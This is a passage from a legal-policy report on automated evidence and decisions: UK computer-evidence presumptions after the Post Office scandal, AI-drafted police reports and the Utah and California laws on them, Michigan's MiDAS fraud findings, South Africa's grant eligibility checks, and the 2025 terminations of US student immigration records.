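One option is to restore section 69, as proposed in a House of Lords amendment in February 2026, but the section might not have prevented Misra's conviction. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that prosecutors could satisfy section 69 by calling someone familiar with the computer's operation, who need not be a technical expert. Long after the section was repealed, Fujitsu's standard witness statements still used its language, assuring courts that the computer had been operating properly or that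 any fault had not affected its data. The Post Office could have used these assurances to meet the old test.

PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British academic project on AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated and recommends moving the burden to the prosecution. An AI system can work perfectly and still give a wrong answer because its outputs are estimates, so asking whether it was "operating properly" does not test how often it is wrong.

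In March, peers led by Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a different rule, which would have abolished the presumption but required proof of reliability only where somebody could reasonably challenge the evidence.

| Rule | What the party relying on the computer must show | What the other side must do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69, until 2000 | That the computer was working properly, or that any fault made no difference | Nothing at first |
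| Presumption, since 2000 | Nothing, unless evidence of a possible fault emerges | Find that evidence |
| Amendment of March 2026 | That the evidence is reliable, if the other side reasonably challenges it | Make a reasonable challenge |

The amendment addresses the most practical objection to reform, which is delay. Prosecutors use computer evidence in a large share of cases, and the government fears delays if they have to prove in each one that every device worked. It therefore wants to limit any change to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program. The change would not cover breathalyser readings, text messages, photographs or data extracted from phones.

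Other countries have stricter rules. The minister wrote to Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must pass formal tests before courts can rely on their output. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice still functioned in those countries.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. According to Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot had left a meeting with the minister believing that she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. New rules could require earlier disclosure or make it easier to challenge a system. But as Arbuthnot noted, they would leave the presumption in place, and it still stands in late 2026. Changing the criminal rules would not help in civil cases either. In 2007 the Post Office won a civil claim against Lee Castleton,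 a subpostmaster who could not afford a lawyer, over a shortfall of about £26,000. The legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

Baroness Kidron, who supported the amendment, asked how someone could contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. That depends on disclosure, and the police now intend to use AI for part of that process too. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced in July 2026 that officers would use AI to review and summarise the material they collect, some of which may help the defence. The volume of material is a real problem, since an average fraud case contains more than four million documents. But if a summary leaves out an error log that undermines the prosecution's case, the effect could be the same as if a lawyer had withheld it.

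American judges are considering a rule for machine-generated evidence. When a party offers such evidence without an expert witness, proposed Rule 707 would require it to meet the standard for expert testimony, including reliable methods (US Courts, 2025). A committee of judges reviewed the proposal in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The rule may not cover a police report that a machine drafted and an officer signed, because the officer can testify to it as their own account.

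### How AI drafts a police report

American police officers write a report on most incidents they attend. Prosecutors use the report to decide on charges, and judges may rely on it when they set bail. Most defendants plead guilty, so no one questions the officer about the report at trial. If a case goes to trial months later, the officer usually rereads the report before testifying.

In April 2024 Axon, the company that makes Tasers and most American police body cameras, launched a tool called Draft One to write the first version. The process has several steps:

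1. The officer's camera uploads its recording to Axon's servers, where software turns the audio into a transcript.
2. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, turns the transcript into a narrative. Axon has set it to keep closely to the transcript.
3. The draft has gaps in brackets where the officer must add something, such as what they saw. A police force can also have the software insert obvious mistakes, to check that officers are reading the draft.
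4. The officer edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and copies it into the force's records system.

At launch, Draft One used only the sound. If a suspect hands over a knife, the transcript contains nothing about it unless somebody mentions it. The software can also pick up irrelevant sound. When police in Heber City, Utah, were trying out two report-writing tools, one picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog.

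A believable mistake is more dangerous than the one in that report, which anyone would notice before signing. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police in 2024 that they would not accept AI-written reports for the time being. They had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

### Why the first draft matters

Axon's Draft One originally kept no copy of the text its AI wrote. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in 2025 that this was deliberate. An Axon product manager had said the company did not want to create more "disclosure headaches" for police forces and prosecutors.

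Suppose a final report states that a man "refused to step back" before an officer pushed him to the ground. On the recording, the officer is shouting, but the man's reply is unclear. The sentence could have got into the report in at least three ways. The AI may have inferred a refusal from the shouting, which the officer left in. The AI may have written that the man did not answer, which the officer changed. Or the draft may have left a gap, which the officer filled from memory.

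The final text is identical in all three cases, but a defence lawyer would want to ask different questions about each. In the first, the officer may not remember a refusal at all. In the second, the lawyer would ask why the officer made the change. In the third, the sentence is ordinary testimony. A court could tell which case it was if it had the first draft, but without that draft nobody can check an officer's claim that the AI chose the words.

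The recording does not solve this problem. If the sound or picture is clear enough, it can show whether the man refused, but not what the officer believed at the time, which often decides whether the use of force was lawful. An officer who reads a fluent draft before writing anything may come to remember the incident as the draft describes it. The American Civil Liberties Union has warned of this effect, which is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. Even if the report and the recording agree, they are not independent evidence, because the software drafted the report from the recording.

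### Does it save time?

The argument for the tool is that officers spend much of their shift on paperwork. Axon says that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, cut report-writing time by 82% in an early trial. The sergeant who tested the software in Heber City said it saved him six to eight hours a week. An Oklahoma City sergeant told the Associated Press that Draft One wrote a better report than he could have, and that it included the colour of a suspect's car, which he did not remember hearing. Human memory is unreliable too, so a draft that stays close to a recording may be more accurate than one written from memory at the end of a night shift.

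A randomised trial by Ian Adams and fellow criminologists found that AI assistance made no significant difference to how long police reports took to write. The trial compared 755 reports written with and without AI by 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. A further comparison of about 6,000 reports from a full year gave the same result. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also tried Draft One and decided not to buy it because it had not saved as much time as they hoped. Officers had to add anything that was visible in the footage but missing from the audio.

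The trial is better evidence than the testimonials, because officers who volunteer to try a new tool may be the ones it suits. However, the trial measured an early version in one department, and language models have improved a great deal since. If officers spend the time checking and correcting the draft, future time savings could come from better drafts or from less checking, and measuring only speed would not show which.

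### What California and Utah require

Utah acted first, with a law in force since May 2025 that requires police forces to have a policy on generative AI. A report written wholly or partly by AI must be labelled as such, and the officer must certify that they have read it and checked it for accuracy.

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, contains similar duties and adds the one that Utah left out. Under this law:

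- The report must state that AI wrote all or part of it, and name the program.
- The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that the facts are true.
- The police force must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- It must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings the draft came from.
- The company that supplies the tool may not sell the data or use it for its own purposes.

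Utah's rules let a defendant know that AI was used in a report, but they rely on the officer's signature to ensure its accuracy. Subpostmasters also signed their accounts, sometimes because they could not otherwise keep their branches open, and a tired officer with more reports to finish has a reason to sign without checking carefully. California's SB 524 lets someone outside the police compare the recording, the draft and the final report. Police there cannot lawfully use a tool that discards its first draft unless they save the draft another way.

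The California law also states that the draft is not the officer's statement. That is fair to officers, who should not have to answer for sentences they deleted. But the law does not require officers to write down what they remember before they see the draft, so a court may know which words the AI wrote and still not know what the officer would have written without it. The law also does not give defendants the draft automatically. Their lawyers have to obtain it through the ordinary rules of disclosure, and in the many cases that end in an early guilty plea, they may never ask for it.

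## Michigan and South Africa: appeals against automated decisions

Someone accused of unemployment fraud in Michigan in 2014 could challenge the finding at five successive stages, the last in court. Few people did, and many learned of the accusation only after the deadline had passed. When software refused South Africans a welfare grant, they had 90 days to appeal, but the rules barred new evidence. Both governments presented appeals as the remedy for the software's mistakes, but in both places appeals left most of those mistakes uncorrected.

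### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared what claimants had reported with records from employers and other agencies. Until August 2015, MiDAS could take a case from the first suspicion to a seized tax refund without an official deciding anything. Chief Judge Sutton (2023), in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, and earlier rulings in the same case describe the process:

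1. MiDAS flagged a mismatch in the records.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. A logic tree, meaning a fixed series of if-then rules, turned the response into a finding. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply.
4. MiDAS sent notices of the finding, with a demand for repayment and a penalty.
5. If the claimant did not protest within 30 days, the finding became final. The agency could then take the money from wages and tax refunds.

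A mismatch can have many causes besides fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. If a claimant reported no income for a week but had earned something in the same quarter, MiDAS automatically found fraud, according to Justia's summary of an appeal ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). Someone who worked in January, lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings in March would fit that pattern. Like Robodebt's averages, a quarterly total does not show when the person earned the money.

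Weekly reporting also caused problems. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. The agency required a weekly figure, so she reported half of each payment, while her employer reported what she had earned each week. If she earned $100 one week and $300 the next, she would have reported $200 for each, and would have seemed to be hiding $100 in the second week. Martin won her case after a year and a half, and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

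### Why so few people appealed

Many claimants never saw the questionnaire. According to the complaint in a later class action, the agency posted it to their online accounts without notifying them by letter or email. People had little reason to open these accounts once their benefits had stopped, but MiDAS often flagged benefits paid months earlier.

Teddy Broe, for instance, received unemployment benefits in 2013. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency ruled him ineligible in July 2014 and then demanded more than $8,000. He was no longer using his account with the agency, and did not write to appeal until April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as too late. That November it ruled in his favour, and it later returned the money.

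Claimants who did find the questionnaire had trouble answering it because it did not explain why the agency suspected them. The first document to set out the accusation was the notice that the agency had already found them to have committed fraud. It was also hard to get an explanation by telephone. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded that when people called the collections department to ask about a finding, staff told them to hang up and dial customer service. The agency's policy was not to transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

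Even a prompt appeal did not always stop the agency from collecting. In December 2014 it told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, although he had been entitled to his benefits and had concealed nothing. He protested on time through the agency's website. The state's hearing office received the protest and sent it back to the agency. In June 2015, before anyone had decided the protest, the agency took his tax refund. He sued in September, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void".

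People whose appeals were heard usually won. Michigan's Auditor General found in 2016 that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding intact, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The Auditor General also found that poor notice had kept people from appealing in time. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, or about 7%. In another 62,784 cases, the person never appealed.

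### Where the 93% figure comes from

The best-known statistic about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a review the agency carried out with the US Department of Labor in late 2016. The agency reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% is therefore a share of the reviewed cases, not of all the cases MiDAS flagged.

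Justia wrongly credits the figure to the Auditor General, possibly through confusion with the finding about appeals. The agency's director, Dale (2023), used the figure in a letter about replacing the system but did not say what it was a percentage of.

The agency completed a larger review in August 2017, covering all 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the first two rows of this table, apart from the rounded totals on the right:

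| How the agency had decided the case | Cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All cases without an appeal | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

For fully automated decisions, 85% is a better estimate than 93% because it covers nearly twice as many cases. If the 40,195 include the 22,427 from the first review, the agency reversed about 74% of the others, so the first batch was worse. The lower rate for cases that went to an investigator may mean that investigators caught mistakes, that the software sent them the stronger cases, or both.

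Some people whose fraud findings were reversed still owed money. The agency said that in most reversals the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to deceive anyone. In an earlier batch, only 5% of reversals involved no overpayment and 13% led to a refund, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). These claims favor the agency and rest on its own records. Its count of reversals is more convincing, since it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often it had been wrong. The agency put total refunds at more than $20.8 million.

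The agency was reluctant to reopen old cases. In 2016 the governor's office said that state law prevented it from reviewing any case more than a year old. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, replied that the US Department of Labor had told him the state could review older cases in which it had broken federal rules (Michigan Public, 2016). The state also risked losing $100 million in federal funding, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*. If the agency had refused to reopen the cases, the only known errors would have been those found through successful appeals, which would have put the error rate at 7% or less.

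### Cahoo: suing the officials

A successful appeal could return someone's money but not compensate them for what had happened in the meantime. In 2017 Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants sued for damages in federal court. Federal civil rights law does not let people claim damages from a state, so the claimants sued three contractors and 19 agency employees. Officials in such cases can plead qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established.

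The plaintiffs won at first. In 2019 the federal appeals court held that, if their allegations were true, the agency had cut off benefits and seized tax refunds without a meaningful hearing beforehand, and that any reasonable official would have known this violated due process. The court did not think it mattered that a computer had made the decision.

Evidence about the officials emerged as the case went on. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against using logic trees to find fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not determine fraud. She answered that her staff had searched the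 federal rules and found no such restriction. When the department issued its finding formally that November, Geskey drafted the agency's reply, which repeated her position.

Meanwhile, the district court refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, and dismissed the claims against every official except Geskey and Moffet-Massey. But it held that the questionnaires were inadequate because they did not tell people what the agency suspected them of.

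In June 2023 the appeals court gave both officials immunity. By then only four plaintiffs remained, and none of them had been cut off while still receiving benefits. The agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and two notices, and had taken their money months or years later. Sutton found no earlier case that clearly required more. He did not decide whether the documents satisfied due process, and the appeal did not cover how the agency delivered them, which had been the main problem for people like Broe.

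The contractors could not rely on the same ruling. The district court had found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, which helped build and run the project, had caused the harm. The companies had also argued that three plaintiffs could not sue because they had gone bankrupt without listing the lawsuit among their assets. The court declined to dismiss the claims on that ground, and the claims against the two companies were still pending in June 2023.

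### Bauserman: suing the state

Bauserman sued the agency itself, in a state court and under Michigan's own constitution. The first dispute was over whether the plaintiffs had met the six-month deadline for filing claims against the state. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the six months began when the agency took someone's property, not when it issued the fraud finding. Bauserman and Broe had therefore filed in time, but a third plaintiff had still filed too late.

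The second dispute was whether the state could be made to pay damages at all. In July 2022 the same court held, by four votes to three, that it could. Justice Cavanagh wrote for the majority that a right without a remedy is not a right. People can therefore claim damages when the state violates Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the task of enforcing the right or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The court found the five-stage appeal inadequate because it could only correct a decision about benefits, while the plaintiffs were complaining that the agency had taken their property without a fair procedure.

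Two of the three dissenting judges, Viviano and Zahra, argued that only the legislature may create a right to damages, and that the majority had not made clear to lawmakers which remedies the court would consider adequate. They thought courts could still order officials to stop violating the constitution. Such an order would have come too late for anyone whose refund the agency had already taken. Justice Clement dissented on narrower grounds. She objected that the majority had replaced an existing test, under which courts weighed several factors before allowing damages, even though the plaintiffs had not asked it to. She would have applied that test and refused damages.

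The ruling allowed about 40,000 workers to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). That autumn, seven years after Bauserman filed his claim, the state settled for US$20 million, separate from the earlier refunds. The Michigan Supreme Court had assumed the allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and the settlement avoided a trial of the facts. Neither lawsuit ended with a judgment that MiDAS had violated anyone's rights.

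### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to more than eight million people. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) accepts applications only online. Software checks each applicant against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. Every month it also checks with the banks, and SASSA refuses anyone whose account received more than R624.

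SASSA's software enforces the eligibility rules for grants. It checks whether applicants have broken them and stops the payment if it decides they have, and the government defends it as a safeguard against fraud. Refusing a grant still differs from imposing a penalty, because SASSA does not accuse the applicant of fraud or take anything they already have. But since the check is repeated every month, a single deposit can cost someone money they were relying on for food.

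The software cannot determine what a deposit was for. Two lawyers writing in Daily Maverick give the example of an unemployed person whose aunt dies. Relatives send this person money for the funeral, and within a week all of it has gone toward the burial. The bank check still counts the money as income, and SASSA refuses the grant.

The databases are also unreliable. allAfrica's *South Africa*, a history of the grant, reports that SASSA turned down 2.1 million people in the first weeks because they appeared in the unemployment-insurance records, and later said that up to 85% of these refusals may have been wrong. A 2021 report by university researchers and a National Treasury team estimated that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, about 35%. Some of the employment data was one to two years old. Because people in South Africa move in and out of work quickly,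 many listed as employed would have lost their jobs by the time they applied.

### An appeal without new evidence

A rejected applicant could appeal online to a tribunal whose members the minister appointed. Regulation 6(c) barred the applicant from submitting "any evidence or information" that SASSA had not received with the application. The application form had no place to upload supporting documents, so the applicant in the funeral example could not send the tribunal the undertaker's invoice.

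The tribunal had only the data that had produced the refusal, so the appeal repeated the original check, which is the circular kind of self-validation. The claimants in the court case later said that 99% of appeals failed. It is very unlikely that this was because SASSA had decided nearly every case correctly, given its own estimates of database errors. A tribunal that cannot see an invoice has little basis for overturning a refusal.

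### The High Court's ruling

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the rules in 2023. On 23 January 2025 Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, ruled for them on most points. His order included the following:

- SASSA must accept applications at its offices as well as online.
- "Income" means money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so a gift or a one-off payment does not count.
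- The rules that authorised the bank and database checks are invalid.
- Applicants may submit new evidence on appeal. The judge achieved this by deleting the word "not" from Regulation 6(c).
- The government must draw up a plan within four months to raise the grant and the income limit.

The government had conceded that the appeal was too narrow. It argued that a wider appeal would deal with wrongful refusals, so the checks could stay. The judge disagreed, partly because even a fair appeal takes time and someone who applies for this grant may need food now.

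He also found that the government had used the checks for an "ulterior purpose", to save money by keeping eligible people out. The Treasury denied this. But the history in allAfrica reports that when the social development department introduced the bank test in 2022, it said it had R44 billion for 10.5 million people and needed the test to stay within that amount. Only 5.2 million people then qualified, although the government itself estimated that 18.3 million had incomes below the limit.

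The judge accepted that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud, but his order removed both automated checks, leaving SASSA with the applicant's declaration and a questionnaire. The Treasury had warned that without the bank check the grant would in effect go to everyone, including people who did not need it. The claimants had proposed a milder order, under which the government would report to the court on its repairs to the bank check and ignore the check's results until the court was satisfied.

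### The government's appeal

Twala gave the government permission to appeal, and the appeal suspended his order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury's lawyer said the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose (Damons 2026, in *South Africa*). He argued that the High Court had disregarded the separation of powers by telling the government how to spend its money. The claimants' lawyer replied that the Treasury was quoting the maximum cost, whereas the claimants were asking for gradual increases. In October, allAfrica reported that the Treasury had since given a lower estimate, in which the annual cost rises from about R36 billion to R74 billion.

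Most of this money would pay for a larger grant and a higher income limit rather than better appeals. Accurate decisions under the existing rules would be expensive too. If 4.5 million people were still wrongly refused, paying each R370 a month would cost about R20 billion a year. A department with a fixed budget saves money on each wrongful refusal, so it has little reason to look for them.

SASSA's lawyer told the judges that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing the software with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". He acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected. Under Regulation 6(c), however, they could not show the tribunal any new proof that the information was wrong.

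The warning about paralysis is more persuasive for first decisions than for appeals. If 450,000 people, a tenth of the 4.5 million, appealed in a year and each file took 20 minutes, the tribunal would need 150,000 hours, or about 83 full-time staff. If the same people had to appeal every month because the same outdated record kept excluding them, it would need about 1,000 staff. A workable appeal would therefore have to correct the record as well as the month's decision.

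The judges asked about people who could not use the system at all. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices could not help those "without the means to even buy a cellphone", and Judge Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown, when online applications began. The government cited self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes.

The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by late November 2026, according to allAfrica. The government has extended the grant to March 2028. It has also delayed its plan for a permanent basic income, because the Treasury insisted on waiting for the ruling.

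### What makes an appeal effective

The two systems failed at different points:

| An effective appeal needs | Michigan, 2013–2015 | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that reaches the person, with reasons | Often went to an unused online account; the questionnaire did not explain the suspicion | No chance to explain a deposit before the refusal |
| Time to respond | 30 days | 90 days |
| New evidence | Allowed at a hearing | Barred |
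| Protection while the appeal is pending | Promised for the first 30 days; the agency took Bauserman's refund while his protest was pending | None; the applicant goes without the grant |
| Relief for people who did not appeal | A review of 62,784 cases, under federal pressure | A court ruling that would cover everyone, now on hold |

People appealing an automated decision need both notice of it and the right to submit new evidence. Michigan's hearings could consider a payslip, but this did not help people who had never heard of the accusation. South Africans had longer to appeal, but the extra time was of little use because they were not allowed to submit new evidence. People also need to know the reason for a decision to choose the right evidence. Martin could have cleared up her case with a few weeks of payslips if the agency had told her at the start which figures did not match.

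If a decision is suspended during an appeal, people may appeal merely to delay payment. With a debt, this does little harm. Michigan could have waited for the result of Bauserman's protest and still taken a later tax refund if he had lost. With a grant, the government would have to pay first and would probably never recover the money from someone with almost no income. But R370 matters far more to that person than to the state, and a wrongful refusal can mean a month without enough food. As a compromise, the government could keep paying existing recipients who fail a monthly check until somebody has looked at their explanation, while new applicants wait.

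People who never appeal are the hardest to protect, because someone has to go looking for them. Once the federal government pressed Michigan's agency to act, it could reverse its findings without hearing from these people because it already had their files. South Africa's High Court struck down the rules themselves, so that nobody would have to appeal individually. But the government's appeal suspended that protection for everyone, and 22 months after the ruling SASSA could still refuse people based on the same checks.

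## US student immigration records in 2025: courts against mass automated action

In spring 2025, US immigration authorities ended the records of thousands of foreign students after checking their names against a criminal database. Judges began ordering the government to restore the records within weeks, and on 25 April it agreed to restore them all. Grant applicants in South Africa had also won in court that year, but their government's appeal suspended the ruling.

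A foreign student needs a visa to enter the United States and a separate legal status, called F-1, to stay there. The State Department issues the visa, which can expire while the student's status continues. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, keeps a record of each student in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS). Universities update these records and use them to check whether a student may study or work.

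### From 1.3 million names to a 15-minute decision

The government had no written plan for the operation, which staff called the Student Criminal Alien Initiative. Most of the known details come from a hearing on 29 April 2025, when Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, a senior Homeland Security official, in a case brought by a student named Akshar Patel. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) gives most of the figures in this table:

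| Step | Who or what did it | Number of students | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare names with the criminal database | Software, in batches | Just under 1.3 million | Two to three weeks |
| Confirm each match and sort by charge and outcome | 10 to 20 employees, with contractors | More than 16,000 matches, reduced to about 6,400 | Not given separately |
| Compare the list with visa records | State Department staff, using its computer systems | 735 on one list | Under 23 hours |
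| Order the terminations | A Homeland Security division chief, by email | The same 735 | 15 minutes |
| Change the SEVIS record | An employee or contractor, choosing a reason from a menu | More than 4,700 by 10 April | Not given |

The government gave the last count to congressional committees, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Trump Administration Restores Thousands of International Student Visas* (2025). Another official later estimated about 5,500 terminations between January and early May.

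Software therefore found the matches, and people made the decisions and probably entered them too. Watson said his staff had reviewed the matches case by case. Twenty people working full-time for three weeks would have had nine minutes for each of the 16,000 matches, even if comparing the names had taken no time. Ten people working for two weeks would have had three minutes. The contractors may have added to the time available.

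The later decisions were faster. Watson sent the list of 735 names to the State Department at 4:58 p.m. on 1 April. The department replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day. It asked how to prioritise revoking the visas of students who still had valid ones, and asked Homeland Security to end the SEVIS records of the others. Fifteen minutes later, at 3:50 p.m., the division chief ordered staff to end the records of everyone on the list. That interval amounts to just over one second per student. The emails show that the decision came from Homeland Security, although a later court order, which Reason quotes, attributes the 15 minutes to the State Department.

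The database, the National Crime Information Center, includes missing persons and people whom police arrested but prosecutors never charged. Watson agreed that it would be wrong to end a student's record merely because the student's name appeared in the database. Patel's entry concerned a reckless-driving citation for speeding and said that the case had been dismissed. He had already told the government about it at least twice.

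Prosecutors dropped a shoplifting charge against Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer-science graduate, after she took a course and did community service. Her entry was also marked "DISMISSED", according to the *Memorandum Opinion* in her case from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The reviewers thus had the information that should have led them to leave both students alone. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* says it is unclear whether the review spared anyone.

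The government checked for errors and found 23 cases in which the student and the person in the database were different people, about 0.4% of the 6,400 names it had referred. This check tested only whether the software had found the right person. It did not address the students' main complaint, which was that a dismissed speeding case was not a lawful reason to act against them.

### A warning or an order to leave

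Under federal regulations, a student loses F-1 status after a conviction for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. A student can also lose status on other grounds, such as dropping out of a course, but not because of a dismissed charge. In 2024 the office that runs SEVIS ended only about six records on its own initiative.

The government's main defence was that ending a record did not end a student's status. Its lawyer, Johnny Walker, told Reyes that Patel had been in the country lawfully throughout, and that the change to his record was a "red flag" for his university or another agency to investigate. On this view, no one had ordered him to leave, so he had little to challenge.

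The records gave a different impression. The reason entered for many students was "otherwise failing to maintain status", and ICE's website said that a student whose record ended for that reason must leave the country immediately. Walker conceded that this was not the right choice from the menu, and guessed that someone had picked it because it was the only option with space for details of the database match. In a separate case, ACLU of New Hampshire (2025), the state branch of the civil liberties group, complained that Watson's sworn statement to the court had left this wording out.

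Universities could not know that the government meant only a warning. Some told students to stop attending classes, and students with jobs risked losing their permission to work. Reyes pointed out that the government could have written to the universities asking them to look into the matches.

### A hundred lawsuits in 20 days

By 25 April a Politico journalist had counted 103 lawsuits filed in the previous 20 days and 50 restraining orders against the government, according to Latin Times (2025). A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure that lasts until a judge can consider the dispute more fully. Common Dreams, also relying on Politico, reported that the orders came from at least 23 states. Some judges denied requests for such orders.

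The first order in the California case that later protected students nationwide came quickly. ICE had ended the record of a student known as John Doe on 28 March. He sued on 7 April and asked for an emergency order on 16 April, and Judge Jeffrey White granted it the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*.

On 25 April, government lawyers announced that ICE was restoring the records while it developed a new policy (Har and Brumback, 2025, *ICE is reversing termination of legal status for international students around US*). This covered students who had never sued. No court had yet ordered the government to restore everyone's records, but the government was losing similar cases across the country and faced dozens more.

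Doe's record had been inactive for up to four weeks, whereas Robodebt continued for more than two and a half years after the first tribunal ruling against it. But a student could still miss an exam or lose a job in four weeks. Fortune reported that one of 133 plaintiffs in an Atlanta case skipped classes, avoided going out and mostly kept his phone switched off.

### Why these students could get to court

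The students had several advantages over people accused by a benefits agency. Many found out promptly because university staff monitored SEVIS. Bushireddy's university wrote to her the day after ICE ended her record, whereas in Michigan the fraud notices often went to online accounts that people no longer used.

The students could also go straight to court. ICE offered no internal appeal, which was unfair to them but meant they didn't have to complete one before suing. Their cases were so similar that lawyers could reuse the same arguments. Patel's lawyer alone represented about 125 students.

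The kind of harm the students faced also helped their case. To get an emergency order, a plaintiff generally has to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right. A court cannot give back a missed term or undo a deportation, whereas losing a tax refund often fails this test because a court can return the money. The order the students wanted was also simple to carry out, because ICE only had to change the record back.

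Finally, the students had a great deal to lose, and some could afford a lawyer. Bushireddy had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on her move and career, whereas the average Robodebt was too small to be worth a lawsuit. But Judge Sparkle Sooknanan observed in Bushireddy's case that only students "with the means to file lawsuits" could bring one.

### The cases after the reversal

The government argued that the lawsuits were moot, meaning the courts had nothing left to decide, because ICE had restored the records and said it had no plans to end them again over the same database entries. Some judges accepted this. In *Tong He v. Noem et al* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed the case because the student had already received what they had asked for. In May 2025 Sooknanan herself refused Bushireddy a longer-lasting injunction because the government's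 assurances had removed the immediate danger.

Most judges did not accept the government's arguments for ending the lawsuits. A defendant that stops doing something only after being sued has to show that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to start again. ICE's new policy, dated 26 April 2025, let it end a record if the State Department had revoked the visa, or if there was evidence that a student was no longer meeting the conditions of their status "for any reason". The policy did not rule out using an arrest as that evidence. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Struggles to Convince Judges to End Foreign Student Lawsuits* (March 2026) reported that at least five judges had rejected the government's arguments within a month.

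The government had two further arguments for keeping the cases out of court. The first was that ending a SEVIS record was not a "final" decision. Courts can generally review only final decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. The second was that complaints about inaccurate government records belonged under a different law, the Privacy Act. Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments in *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026). He held that ending the record was final because it had legal consequences and no further stage, and that the Privacy Act does not let Indian citizens like the plaintiff, Manoj Mashatti, sue. The government's Privacy Act argument would therefore have left Mashatti with no court to go to.

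Leon granted Mashatti an emergency order six days after he sued, but the final judgment took 15 months. Bushireddy won her final judgment in March 2026, after 11 months. Courts could stop the immediate harm quickly but took much longer to decide whether the government had broken the law.

Restoring the records did not undo everything. SEVIS permanently keeps a history of each termination. The State Department did not restore the visas it had revoked, which Watson put at more than 3,000, so some students will need a new interview at a US consulate. According to AIP, the government had not resumed the mass terminations by March 2026, but the State Department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, mostly after students had encounters with the police. The department has not said whether it still relies on simple database matches.

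### Trump v. CASA and people who did not sue

On 22 May 2025 White issued a preliminary injunction protecting affected students nationwide while the case continued. It barred the government from arresting them because of the terminations. It also barred the government from terminating their restored records again for any reason not listed in the regulations, unless the court approved. He wanted to give students "a measure of stability and certainty", according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025).

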